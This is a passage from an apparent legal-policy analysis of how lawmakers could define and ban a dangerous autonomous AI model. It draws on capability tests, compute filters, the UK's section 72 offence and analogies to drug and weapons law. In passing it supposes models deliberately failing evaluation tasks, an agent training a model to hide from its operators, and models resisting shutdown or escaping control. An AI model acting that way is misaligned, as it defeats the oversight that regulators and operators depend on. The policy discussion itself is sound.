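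With a limit of $5 million, another company could make L illegal by publishing the recipe, and everyone who had downloaded L could become a criminal. Before publication, anyone who wanted to turn L into M would also have had to pay for experiments to find the method. Afterwards, whether L fell within the limit would depend on chip prices and on how efficiently the tester assumed the chips would run.

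A low limit would only delay the point at which L becomes illegal. If the cost of turning L into M fell 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli's estimate for AI in general suggests, it would drop below $100,000 in about three and a half to five years. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take one and a half to two years. Those rates come mainly from training models from scratch and may not apply to further training, but the cost will almost certainly fall. The statute could set the budget in computing operations instead of dollars, which would remove the effect of falling chip prices. It would also have to limit testers to methods that existed by a set date, or L would still become illegal as methods improved.

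The last two rows of the table show a worse problem. Training L on M's answers might give it the ability for less than $2,400, although distillation often fails to transfer harder skills. Replacing L's weights with M's would certainly give it the ability. Since anyone can "modify" a model by overwriting its weights, the phrase, read literally, would ban every model of the same design as soon as M's weights were public. The statute should therefore forbid the tester to use a banned model's weights or outputs, or anything made from them.

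Suppose somebody publishes an adapter for L that another team trained independently, and L exceeds the limit when a user loads it. L is then easily modified, because combining the two files takes almost no effort. But banning L would punish all its users for a file that most of them have never seen. It would be fairer to treat the pair as the banned model and leave L lawful without the adapter. The same reasoning applies to L and M's recipe. L may be only one training run away from M's ability, but a legislator can punish the people who carry out that run instead of banning L.

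### Leaked questions and changing scores

A fixed list of tasks gives the most precise score, but only while the tasks stay secret. Once they appear on the web, a developer may train on them by accident. Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks have leaked and a model has memorised the solutions. If it can really solve 40% of long tasks, it will score about

20 + (0.4 × 80) = 52,

which exceeds the limit. A public list also tells an evader exactly which tasks to train a model to fail. The agency could publish examples of each kind of task, keep the real ones secret and replace them regularly.

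Keeping the test secret protects it but makes it harder to challenge. A defendant needs to know whether the tasks were fair, the testing program worked and the model met the conditions for success. This is especially difficult with a classified benchmark, such as the one in the June order. A judge could appoint an expert with access to the tasks to repeat the test and report the results without disclosing the tasks. That would help the defendant find errors, but it would not help people who want to check a model before they download it.

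If this year's tasks are harder than last year's, a model's score could drop from 55% to 45% without the model becoming any less dangerous. To correct for this, the agency could keep M in its laboratory and run it on every new version of the test. The law could then ban models that do at least as well as M, or come within a stated distance of it, on the same tasks. Using the same tasks also reduces the error in the comparison, because both models face the same easy and difficult ones. If M and another model have similar overall scores but get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 9 points. It would be about 14 points if each model had a separate set of 100 tasks.

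Changes to the test set-up are harder to handle. A better program for running agents can raise the score of weights that people downloaded years earlier. If the agency always uses the best program available, a lawful model can become illegal without being modified. If it keeps using the program from the year the law took effect, it will gradually underestimate what criminals can do. A reasonable compromise would be to update the program on announced dates and give holders time to delete any model that newly exceeds the limit. If the definition is based on human performance, the statute would also have to say whether the people in the comparison can use AI during the test, since they may now use it in their work.

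Advocates of capability limits can fairly reply that every other definition has some of these problems, only less visibly. A compute threshold is easy to state, but it also depends on someone's judgement about which models are dangerous. Descent from M is harder to dispute when records exist, but it covers the hospital's tool whether or not the tool is dangerous. A capability test makes errors too, but it tries to measure what the legislator fears, and the agency can reduce the errors by paying for more tasks.

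### Using training compute to choose what to test

Testing every model would be too expensive to be practical. Running a 100-task test on each of the 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' study would cost $9.3 billion if each task required $50 of computing. If the limit refers to human performance, someone would also have to test people. A single human attempt at each of 2,400 tasks, at 20 hours a task, would take 48,000 hours of skilled work and cost $4.8 million at $100 an hour.

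The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, therefore advises regulators to use training compute as a first filter. Regulators would examine models above a threshold more closely, and the models' capabilities would then determine which rules apply. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, takes this approach. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill would send models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal programme that evaluates them for dangerous abilities, with fines of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

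The saving is large. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and running even the 2,400-task test on all of them would cost at most $12 million in computing. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before paying for it, so it knows ahead of time whether the model will need a test.

However, the filter brings back the gaps in a compute threshold. The table shows which models a score would cover, both alone and with the $100,000 limit on modification, and which models a filter at 10^25 operations would select for testing.

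| Case | Score alone | Score, or easily modified | Sent for testing at 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copy | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Covered unless compression lowers the score too far | Probably covered | Yes |
| 3. Medical fine-tune | Not covered | Depends on the cost of restoring the ability | Yes |
| 4. Merged model | Depends on its score | Depends on its score and the cost of raising it | If its parents' training counts |
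| 5. Adapter alone | Nothing to test | Nothing to test | No |
| 6. Student of M | Covered if it learned the ability | Covered if it has the ability or can cheaply acquire it | No |
| 7. Trained on a web crawl | Covered if it has the ability | Covered if it has the ability or can cheaply acquire it | Depends on its size |
| 8. M's recipe applied to L | Covered if it scores as M does | Covered | Yes |
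| 9. Unrelated equivalent | Covered | Covered | Depends on efficiency |
| L, M's lawful parent | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

If M scored 55% and its 4-bit copy lost as much as Dong and colleagues found on real-world applications, a law based only on scores would allow it, even though the copy would keep most of M's ability.

Case 6 shows why the offence should depend on the score and not on the compute filter. If a model had to exceed both the compute and score thresholds to be illegal, a small student with all of M's ability would be lawful. The agency should instead use compute to decide which models it must test automatically, and keep the power to test any other model if it has a reason, such as many downloads, unusual results on public benchmarks or signs of distillation from M.

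A short test can make those additional checks affordable. The agency could give each suspected model 100 tasks and stop if it solved 35 or fewer. A model exactly at the limit would score that low less than once in 500 tests, provided the tasks are independent and the model is not deliberately failing them. Models that did better would go on to the 2,400-task test. Testing most harmless models would cost $5,000 each instead of $120,000, and the agency could spend the savings on trying to draw out abilities that a model's developer had hidden.

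## Defining a banned model by its purpose

The UK has enacted a ban that depends on what a model's developer intended, which a capability test does not measure. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess a "thing", including an AI model, that somebody made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children. Section 72 applies in England and Wales, and the Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

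The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

### The wording of section 72

British law already banned AI-generated abuse images, but not the models that offenders build to produce them. Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, told a Commons committee that offenders fine-tune models for this purpose and sell them to one another at a significant profit (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2025).

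Section 72 makes it a crime to make or adapt something for the purpose of producing abuse images or "facilitating" their production. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply something made or adapted for that purpose. The maximum sentence for either offence is five years in prison.

"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A file of weights is information in electronic form, so it would not help a defendant to argue that weights are not a complete model. The government added "service" late in the bill's passage. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the change because modern AI is often a cloud service and not just a program on a hard drive (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Someone who sells access to such a model can therefore commit the offence without sending customers the weights.

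"Make" covers training a model from scratch, and "adapt" covers fine-tuning one. An earlier draft of the offence, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, made it an offence to "adapt" an abuse-image generator which, read literally, meant altering something that was already one. The final wording covers anyone who adapts an ordinary model to become an abuse-image generator. Adapting the model is an offence even if nobody has used it to produce an image.

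"Possess" covers people who neither built nor used the model, although they have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. "Offer to supply" lets police act against a seller before the seller transfers any file.

"Facilitating" extends the ban to things that cannot produce an image on their own. The clearest example is an adapter, which most of the earlier definitions did not cover. The word probably also covers a set of images that someone assembled to train such a model. It does not cover an ordinary graphics card or training program, because nobody made those for abuse. Written instructions fall under a separate offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", which the Act extends to guidance on using AI and which carries a maximum sentence of three years. Banning possession of written instructions would be much harder under American free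 speech law.

English law has long used the phrase "made or adapted for use". The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for causing injury, or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A flick knife is made for injury, a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, and a kitchen knife counts only if its carrier intends to hurt someone. Section 72 has no equivalent rule about intent. A person who downloads a general image model and plans to misuse it does not possess a banned model until someone adapts it, although any abuse images he makes are illegal.

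### The offence for fake intimate images

Section 99 of the same Act deals with tools for making fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. It uses similar words but differs in several ways.

| | Section 72, child abuse images | Section 99, fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | An offence | An offence |
| Possession | An offence | Not an offence |
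| How a court decides purpose | Not stated | What a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

The sections also differ in whose purpose counts when someone supplies a model. Under section 99, it is an offence to supply a thing "for use as" a generator, so the seller's purpose is enough. A person who sold an ordinary image model, unchanged, as a nudification tool could be guilty. But under section 72, the thing must have been made or adapted for abuse, so a seller who falsely advertised an ordinary model as an abuse-image generator would have a defence on the wording.

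Section 72's approach is safer for a ban on possession because a file's history stays the same when it changes hands. A rule based on the latest seller's purpose could make a lawful file illegal when it is resold. Section 99 avoids that problem because it does not ban possession.

### What a purpose test covers

Section 72 applies to an abuse-image generator whether someone builds it by fine-tuning, merging, distillation or training from scratch, and renaming or compressing the file makes no difference. It therefore needs no list of file hashes, measure of descent from another model or capability score. The ban also appears to cover a model that works badly, because the test is what someone made it for and the section sets no minimum quality.

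It also excludes most developers. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. This describes the target fairly, but section 72 contains no exemption for developers, so a company that deliberately built such a model would also be guilty.

Several members of the House of Lords thought the ban missed the larger problem. Clement-Jones said the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" that people can easily manipulate into producing the same images, and Lord Russell of Liverpool called models designed primarily for abuse "the tip of the iceberg" (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). Both supported an amendment from Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on children's safety online. It would have required providers to assess whether people could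 use their services to make abuse images, to report any risk within two working days and to agree on a remedy within 14 days. The penalty could have reached £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater (UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2026)).

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, and could create legal uncertainty. He preferred to bring more chatbots under that Act and to let authorised testers check models without risking prosecution. The duty Kidron proposed does not appear in section 72. On 18 March the Lords approved a different proposal, which would make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In June, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) identified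 no immediate risk to developers from that proposal.

Kidron and Hanson were partly arguing about different legal tools. A possession offence is a poor way to deal with a general model, because millions of people may have a copy for ordinary reasons. A duty on the provider can reduce misuse without making those people criminals, but it achieves little once the weights are public, because the provider no longer controls them.

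### Proving what a model was for

A prosecutor usually has to infer purpose from circumstances. The best evidence is probably the maker's messages, the captions on the training images, or a sales page. The evidence is sometimes overwhelming. For example, the factsheet describes an anonymous web page that linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

Training data can be strong evidence of a model's purpose but can also mislead. During the Commons debate, Harriet Cross, speaking for the Conservatives, listed "an AI model trained on abusive images" among the things the ban would cover. Kidron later told the Lords that Stanford researchers had found abuse images in the datasets used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Stable Diffusion would be illegal under Cross's description, even though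 its developers were building a general tool.

How the images got into the training data is what matters. If a web crawl of five billion pictures contains 1,000 illegal ones, or one in five million, the developer may not know about them. But if the same 1,000 images make up half of a fine-tuning set, somebody almost certainly chose them.

Defining a banned model by its purpose could make one file illegal and an identical file lawful. According to the factsheet, some offenders train models on the likeness of a specific child. The photographs may be innocent, so an offender's adapter could be identical to one that a parent made for birthday cards. The police could not tell the two apart by examining the weights, and would need the maker's messages, other files or record of use.

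Someone who receives a copy may also have a different purpose from its maker. Under the wording of section 72, an abuse-image generator remains one when a researcher downloads it to study how to detect its output, so the researcher needs a defence or official permission. In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal held that downloading an indecent photograph counts as "making" one, because it creates a new copy. If a court applied that reasoning to models, an offender who downloaded a general model such as Stable Diffusion for abuse might have "made" a thing for that use. This would bring back much of the kitchen-knife rule that Parliament left out, and one person could be breaking the law by downloading a model that another could lawfully download unmodified.

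Section 72 does not specify whether abuse must be a model's only or main purpose. Kidron believed that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse. The note to her amendment used "specifically designed", and Russell used "primarily". None of these qualifiers is in section 72. If a developer adapts a model for ten kinds of image and one of them is abuse, the model is "adapted for use" for abuse on the ordinary meaning of the words. A court should probably convict the developer, because otherwise anyone could escape conviction by adding a second purpose.

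But people who later download that model for the other nine purposes would also possess a banned model. If one of them retrained it for architectural drawings, it is unclear whether the result would still be banned. The retrainer's purpose was lawful, but the weights might keep everything the first developer trained into them. The word "adapted" does not settle whether a later adaptation replaces an earlier one or adds to it.

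### Carrying the approach over to autonomous AI

A legislator could apply the same formula to Model M by banning any model "made or adapted for use for completing long tasks without human help". Suppose M's developer trained it to do office work that takes people several days. The table shows how the ban would apply to each of the nine cases.

| Case | Covered? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copy | Yes | The aim of M's developer |
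| 2. 4-bit copy | Yes | The same aim, since compression adds no new one |
| 3. Medical fine-tune | Unclear | Whether the hospital's aim replaces the developer's |
| 4. Merged model | Unclear | Why someone merged the models, and whether M's original purpose still counts |
| 5. Adapter alone | Possibly | Whether its maker wanted M to handle long tasks, if the ban includes "facilitating" |
| 6. Student of M | Probably | Whether its developer wanted the ability, even if the training failed |
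| 7. Trained on a web crawl | Depends | What its developer wanted, regardless of M's pages |
| 8. M's recipe applied to L | Yes | The second team's wish to reproduce M |
| 9. Unrelated equivalent | Probably | Whether its team was aiming at long tasks |

This wording covers M's equivalents well, but it also bans much of what the AI industry builds. Developers openly design coding assistants and research agents to work for hours unaided, and many of those are weaker than M. The legislator could exempt these weaker models by adding a minimum level of ability, but a court would then also need a capability test.

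The law could instead name a harmful purpose, such as attacking computer networks. That definition would not cover the coding assistants, but it would also miss M, because M's developer intended it for office work. Someone who fine-tuned M for attacks would break the law, but anyone could still legally keep the original.

Section 72 works because almost nobody may lawfully create the images, so a tool made for creating them has hardly any lawful use. Long tasks, however, can be lawful or unlawful. Twenty hours of work on a company's network could be a security audit or a break-in, and both require the same skills. President Trump's June order even promotes the use of highly capable models for cyber defence. Chemical weapons law faces a similar difficulty with chemicals that have peaceful uses, and it also relies on purpose.

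A purpose test is weakest against dangers the developer didn't intend. Legislators who fear that an AI system will resist being shut down are mostly worried about this kind of danger. A ban on models "made for" escaping human control would cover a model built by a saboteur but not one built by a careless company, even if the company's model were more likely to escape.

As AI systems do more of the work of building models, it may also become harder to say whose purpose counts. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Baroness Doocey says that Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, believes chatbots escape some duties under the Online Safety Act because the law does not treat them as having intent. If a company told an agent only to improve a model's sales, and the agent trained the model to hide from its operators, a prosecutor might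 find no person who had made the model for that purpose.

The approach works better for particular alterations than for whole models. A law could make it an offence to adapt a model so that it ignores shutdown commands or helps with attacks it would otherwise refuse to assist. Few people other than safety researchers have a lawful reason to do either. The law could authorise those researchers, as Britain plans to do for testers of image models. The offence would cover someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards, whichever model they start from.

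Section 99's defence of "all reasonable steps" could protect developers with lawful aims, but it would be hard to apply to open weights. If anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply, as with the Zhipu model, a court might decide that adding them was all a developer could reasonably do, or that the reasonable step was not to publish the weights.

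## How drug, weapon and pathogen laws treat close variants

Lawmakers had to deal with near-copies long before AI models. Chemists change a few atoms in a banned drug, gun companies sell pistols as kits of unfinished parts, and laboratories weaken dangerous bacteria to make vaccines. Laws on drugs, guns, pathogens and chemical weapons already use most of the kinds of definition that a ban on Model M could use.

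### Listing drugs one molecule at a time

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Listing a molecule has the same weakness as listing a file's hash, because a small change to either produces something not on the list.

Scientists have described more than 1,400 analogues (variants with a related structure) of fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller, according to *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*. Only 14 of them are on the international control lists.

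The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can list a new drug for two years in an emergency, but only after finding it. Westlake (2025), a Wisconsin doctor who campaigned for a broader ban, told a House committee that doctors in his state alone had faced more than nine nearly identical fentanyl variants before anyone listed them.

### Similar structure and similar effect

Congress tried to cover close variants of controlled drugs in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, sets out the Act's test. A drug sold for human consumption counts as an analogue if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug and it has, is intended to have, or is claimed to have a similar or stronger effect.

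Prosecutors have to prove both similarities again in every trial, usually with several expert witnesses. Under *McFadden v. United States*, they also have to prove what the defendant knew. Justice Department officials told GAO that juries could reach different conclusions about the same drug. In 1992 a federal judge dismissed charges over a drug called AET because scientists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of two banned hallucinogens, according to a case note on the drug information site Erowid.

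An AI version of the test would ban any model whose weights and abilities are both substantially similar to M's. It would probably cover case 8, the model made by applying M's recipe to L, without requiring proof that anyone copied M. It would also exclude L and the medical fine-tune, which lack M's ability. But every light fine-tune of L has weights very close to M's, so the capability test would decide most trials. If claimed abilities counted, testing would be unnecessary, but someone could be convicted because their model card exaggerated what the model can do.

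### Banning a whole class

In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, and Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. The Attorney General may publish a list of examples, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't listed. Drugs in other schedules are exempt, including fentanyl itself, which doctors use.

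Five kinds of change can cover thousands of molecules because chemists can combine them. If each of the five parts of the molecule had four alternatives to the original, there would be 5^5 − 1 = 3,124 variants. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* puts the real number at about 4,800, of which law enforcement has encountered about 44.

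The main evidence that the class ban worked is a fall in police encounters with analogues that the DEA had not listed by name. Laboratories reported 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 and 787 in 2018 and 2019, a drop of 89%. GAO did not determine the cause. Shortly before the class ban, the DEA had listed 11 analogues individually, which removed them from the later count. Those 11 accounted for 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. The earlier figure appears to include them. If they are counted in both periods, the number fell to 5,852, a drop of about 17%.

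DEA officials believe the ban also discouraged traffickers from inventing new variants. That is plausible, but prosecutors rarely needed the ban and had brought only eight cases under it by December 2020. Most fentanyl trafficking cases involve ordinary fentanyl, and the number of people sentenced for trafficking it rose from 895 in the 2019 fiscal year to 3,639 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025).

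Some suppliers may have switched to a different family of drugs. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the American and Chinese class bans to the spread of opioids unrelated to fentanyl. The most common are the nitazenes, which fall outside the fentanyl class because they have a different core structure. *Nitazenes* reports that the first to spread widely appeared in 2019. This timing is consistent with the bans having caused the switch, but does not prove it. A ban on M's close relatives could likewise push people towards case 9, the equally capable model of a different design.

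### Harmless and useful members of the class

The class also covers substances that nobody has tested. By March 2021 the health department had analysed 15 drugs in the class and found that all were active opioids with high potential for abuse. But laboratories had found these drugs in police seizures, and traffickers have little reason to sell drugs that don't work. The 15 results are therefore weak evidence about the thousands of variants that no trafficker had chosen. Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*, told Congress that the Food and Drug Administration had found members of the class that did not activate the receptor behind opioid harms. The agency had data on fewer than 30 substances, too few to evaluate the whole class.

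A ban based on chemical structure can also cover useful drugs. The DEA had already listed by name 31 analogues that fit the class definition, and five of them were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. One is remifentanil, a painkiller used in surgery. A structural ban on nitazenes could likewise cover useful drugs. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* (Gomez, Ventriglia et al., 2026) describes a nitazene that relieved pain in rodents without suppressing their breathing.

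Health officials told GAO that adding a drug's effect to the definition would exclude more harmless substances. Congress did this in 2012 for synthetic cannabis, which it defined by structure and by action on a brain receptor. The DEA preferred structure alone for fentanyl because, if the definition included effect, nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. A legislator banning AI models faces the same choice between a rule that people can apply immediately and one that covers fewer harmless models.

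The interagency plan that Throckmorton presented would have banned the class by structure but required the Justice Department to remove any member within 90 days of health officials finding it harmless. Congress left out the removal requirement, and the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that only the ordinary, slower procedure is available. Congress did make research easier by letting scientists already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs start some government-funded or approved projects 30 days after notifying the DEA.

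A class ban on AI models could cover every model with M's design whose weights are within a stated distance of M's. The table compares this kind of ban with the analogue test.

| Object | Similar weights and ability | Weights close to M's |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, exact copy | Covered | Covered |
| Case 2, 4-bit copy | Probably covered | Covered |
| Case 3, medical fine-tune | Not covered | Covered |
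| Case 4, merged model | Covered if it kept the ability | Covered |
| Case 5, adapter alone | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cases 6, 7 and 9, models of other designs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Case 8, M's recipe applied to L | Probably covered | Covered if close enough |
| L and its lawful fine-tunes | Not covered | Many covered unless exempt |

The last row shows the main problem with the class ban. In the earlier example with invented weights, L and the merged model have the same correlation with M to four decimal places, 0.9988. A limit that covers the merged model would therefore also cover L unless the law exempted L, as American law exempts fentanyl. The law would also have to exempt L's lawful fine-tunes, and new ones could appear every day.

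### Banning drugs by effect alone

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the production and supply of any substance, whatever its chemical structure, that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Possession for personal use is legal outside prison.

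A 2018 Home Office review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs, but that street dealers had taken over some of the trade. There was also dispute over whether the definition covered drugs that affect the brain only indirectly. The government's drug advisers concluded in 2016 that the Act did not cover "poppers", which work this way, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about laughing gas, that an indirect effect is enough.

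This definition covers a drug that still works, however its molecular structure is changed, and an equivalent ban on M's ability would cover case 9. But the British Act sets no minimum strength and relies on exemptions. A ban on every model that can do long tasks would have to exempt a great many lawful assistants, so a capability threshold is more practical. Leaving possession legal also makes sense when buyers can't easily tell what a substance does, and people who download models have the same difficulty.

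### Bump stocks and the limits of a mechanical definition

American law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger, so that it fires almost as fast as some machine guns. The recoil resets the trigger, and the shooter's forward pressure on the rifle fires the next shot.

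The federal firearms agency, ATF, had decided more than ten times that rifles with these bump stocks were not machine guns. It changed its position after a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, and ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks within 90 days. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ATF had exceeded its powers, because the trigger still resets between shots and each shot therefore requires a separate function of the trigger.

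ATF argued that this reading made the law easy to evade. The Supreme Court replied that the law still had plenty of effect without covering bump stocks. A court could likewise refuse to extend a ban on models "computed from M's weights" to a student model trained on M's answers, however capable the student was, because the ban would still cover ordinary copies. An agency could not safely rely on a court to fill that gap, so the legislature would have to cover student models expressly.

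Two other features of the machine-gun law would help. It covers parts designed and intended for converting a weapon into a machine gun, even without the weapon. Similar wording could cover an adapter that gives L the banned ability. The law also covers weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In an AI ban, "restore" could apply to a copy of M whose ability someone had suppressed, but not to L, which never had the ability.

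### Gun kits and unfinished models

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so or "may readily be converted" to do so. Companies began selling kits of parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a kit was not yet a firearm. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

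ATF responded in 2022 with a rule covering kits that buyers can readily complete. The agency considers how easy the work is, how much time, expertise and equipment it takes, and whether the other necessary parts are available. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2, rejecting a claim that the Act could never cover kits. One kit had everything necessary for a pistol, and a buyer could assemble it in about 20 minutes with common tools. That was no harder than converting a starter gun, which the Act expressly covers. The Court did not decide how much work a kit would have to require to fall outside the Act.

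The Act requires an object to be both a weapon and readily convertible. The Supreme Court reasoned that a word such as "weapon" can describe an unfinished object if its intended function is clear. ATF's rule on frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism, likewise excludes raw castings that nobody can yet identify as gun parts.

Suppose M's developer had stopped 95% of the way through training L into M, before the model passed the legal limit, and somebody leaked the result. Finishing it would take 5% of 2 × 10^24 operations, or 10^23. At the usual rates, this would cost $120,000 to $560,000 and take roughly five to eleven weeks on 100 GPUs. A court could reasonably call the leaked file an unfinished M, because the developer was training it to become M.

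L is a poor match for the pistol kit, even though M's recipe is public and anyone can rent the equipment. L needs 20 times as much further training, and its developer released it as a finished model with many lawful uses. A rule that covered only an identifiable unfinished M would protect L better than one that covered any "easily modified" model. But if somebody packaged L with an adapter that gave it M's ability, the package would be very much like a kit.

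It is less clear whether the leaked file is "readily" convertible. Eleven weeks is much longer than 20 minutes, but a person might spend only a few hours starting and checking the run while GPUs do the rest. The statute should state whether the limit applies to human labour, elapsed time or cost.

### Chemical weapons and the purpose rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines lists with a general rule. Its three schedules list individual chemicals and whole families of them, and determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. The general rule, not the schedules, defines a chemical weapon. It covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

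A new variant is therefore illegal as a weapon before anyone lists it. Member states added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the schedules after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, with effect from 2020, but using a Novichok as a weapon was already prohibited. The general rule also covers chlorine, which is not on the schedules because industry uses it widely.

Such a broad rule can also cover minor crimes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the American law that implements the treaty against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox, burning the rival's thumb. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime.

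A ban on M could use lists in the same way. Hosting sites could use the listed hashes and names to identify files to remove immediately, while a general rule covered unlisted equivalents. The general rule would need a capability threshold as well as a purpose test, because M's developer intended it for ordinary office work. The treaty's condition on quantities is harder to apply to M. Someone holding a tonne of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim it is for medical research, but one copy of M is enough for either research or crime. An enforcer could instead look at how much computing power the holder uses to run M and for what tasks.

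### Weakened pathogens and the medical fine-tune

The US select agent rules require laboratories to register and meet security requirements to possess listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. The rules also cover genetically modified versions of these agents, and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Possessing that genetic material can therefore count as possessing the virus, much as an encrypted copy of a model file with its key counts as M under the recovery test.

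Some listed organisms have weakened strains that are useful in vaccines and research. Anyone can ask the government to exclude a strain from the rules by sending a written request with scientific evidence. Officials grant the request if the strain does not pose a severe threat, and publish the exclusion online. An applicant can appeal a refusal. The strain used in the standard anthrax vaccine for livestock is excluded. If someone restores or increases an excluded strain's ability to cause disease, the rules apply to it again.

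The hospital in case 3 could use a similar procedure. It would submit its medical model, and the authority would check whether modest retraining restored the ability. If the model passed, the authority would publish its hash, and other hospitals could use the same file without applying. Anyone who retrained it to recover the ability would have a banned model.

This answers the main objection to a ban on descendants, but it puts the burden of applying on people with harmless models. A hospital might manage that, but a hobbyist with a translation tool probably would not. The select agent rules also let registered laboratories keep a strain while they apply, and the hospital would need the same protection for its model.

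### Where the comparisons fail

People use up drugs, so dealers need a continuing supply, which police can reduce by closing a laboratory or seizing a shipment. Deleting one copy of M does not reduce supply in this way, because anyone with another copy can easily replace it. A class ban that reduced drug supplies might therefore do much less against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

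A more basic difference is that no one can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will do, such as whether a model with 70 billion weights will complete a 20-hour task. The weights are easy to read because the file lists them exactly. Determining a molecule's structure takes more work, though a competent laboratory can do it from a small sample, and another laboratory should get the same answer. But scientists have studied for decades how opioids' structures relate to their effects, and they can often predict what a new variant will do. Exceptions include two fentanyl analogues that the DEA banned in 1985, lifting the ban in 1986.

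An enforcer therefore has to run the model, and the model's score depends on test settings that a defendant can dispute. Tests of a drug's effects can also produce conflicting results, but a ban based on chemical structure only requires a laboratory to identify the molecule in a sample.

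## People who hold a banned model without knowing it

People who hold an AI model often cannot tell what it is, so a ban on possessing Model M could apply to people who never chose to have it.

Suppose an insurance company buys claims software that its supplier built on a renamed fine-tune of M, much as Anysphere built Cursor's model on one of Moonshot's. If the software runs on the insurer's servers, the insurer holds weights that descend from M. If the supplier runs it, the insurer receives only text and holds no weights.

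A university researcher could get M through a mirror, an automatic copy of part of a public model hub. A novelist could get it by installing a writing program that includes the 4-bit copy, a file of about 40 gigabytes.

A developer can come to hold a banned model because the agency changes how it tests, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the law bans models that complete 50% of the agency's long tasks, and a developer's model completes 48%. If the agency then adopts a better program for running agents and the score rises to 54%, the developer and everyone who downloaded the model now hold a banned model.

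What these people could have checked depends on the definition.

| Definition | What a holder can check | Cost | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Hashes, against the published schedule | Seconds or minutes of computing | Almost none, since the ban excludes altered files |
| Name or developer | The label and the supplier's word | Free | Someone may have renamed the model |
| Inherited weights | The supplier's records, or a fingerprint that the authority publishes | An email, or some computing | Records may be missing and fingerprints can mislead |
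| Training on outputs | The developer's training records | An email, if the developer replies | Most holders cannot get the records |
| Architecture or compute | The settings file and the developer's published total | Free | Many developers publish no total |
| Capability | A score on long tasks | $5,000 for 100 tasks, $120,000 for 2,400 | Scores near the limit settle little |
| Purpose | The sales page and model card | Free | The maker's aim may appear only in private messages |

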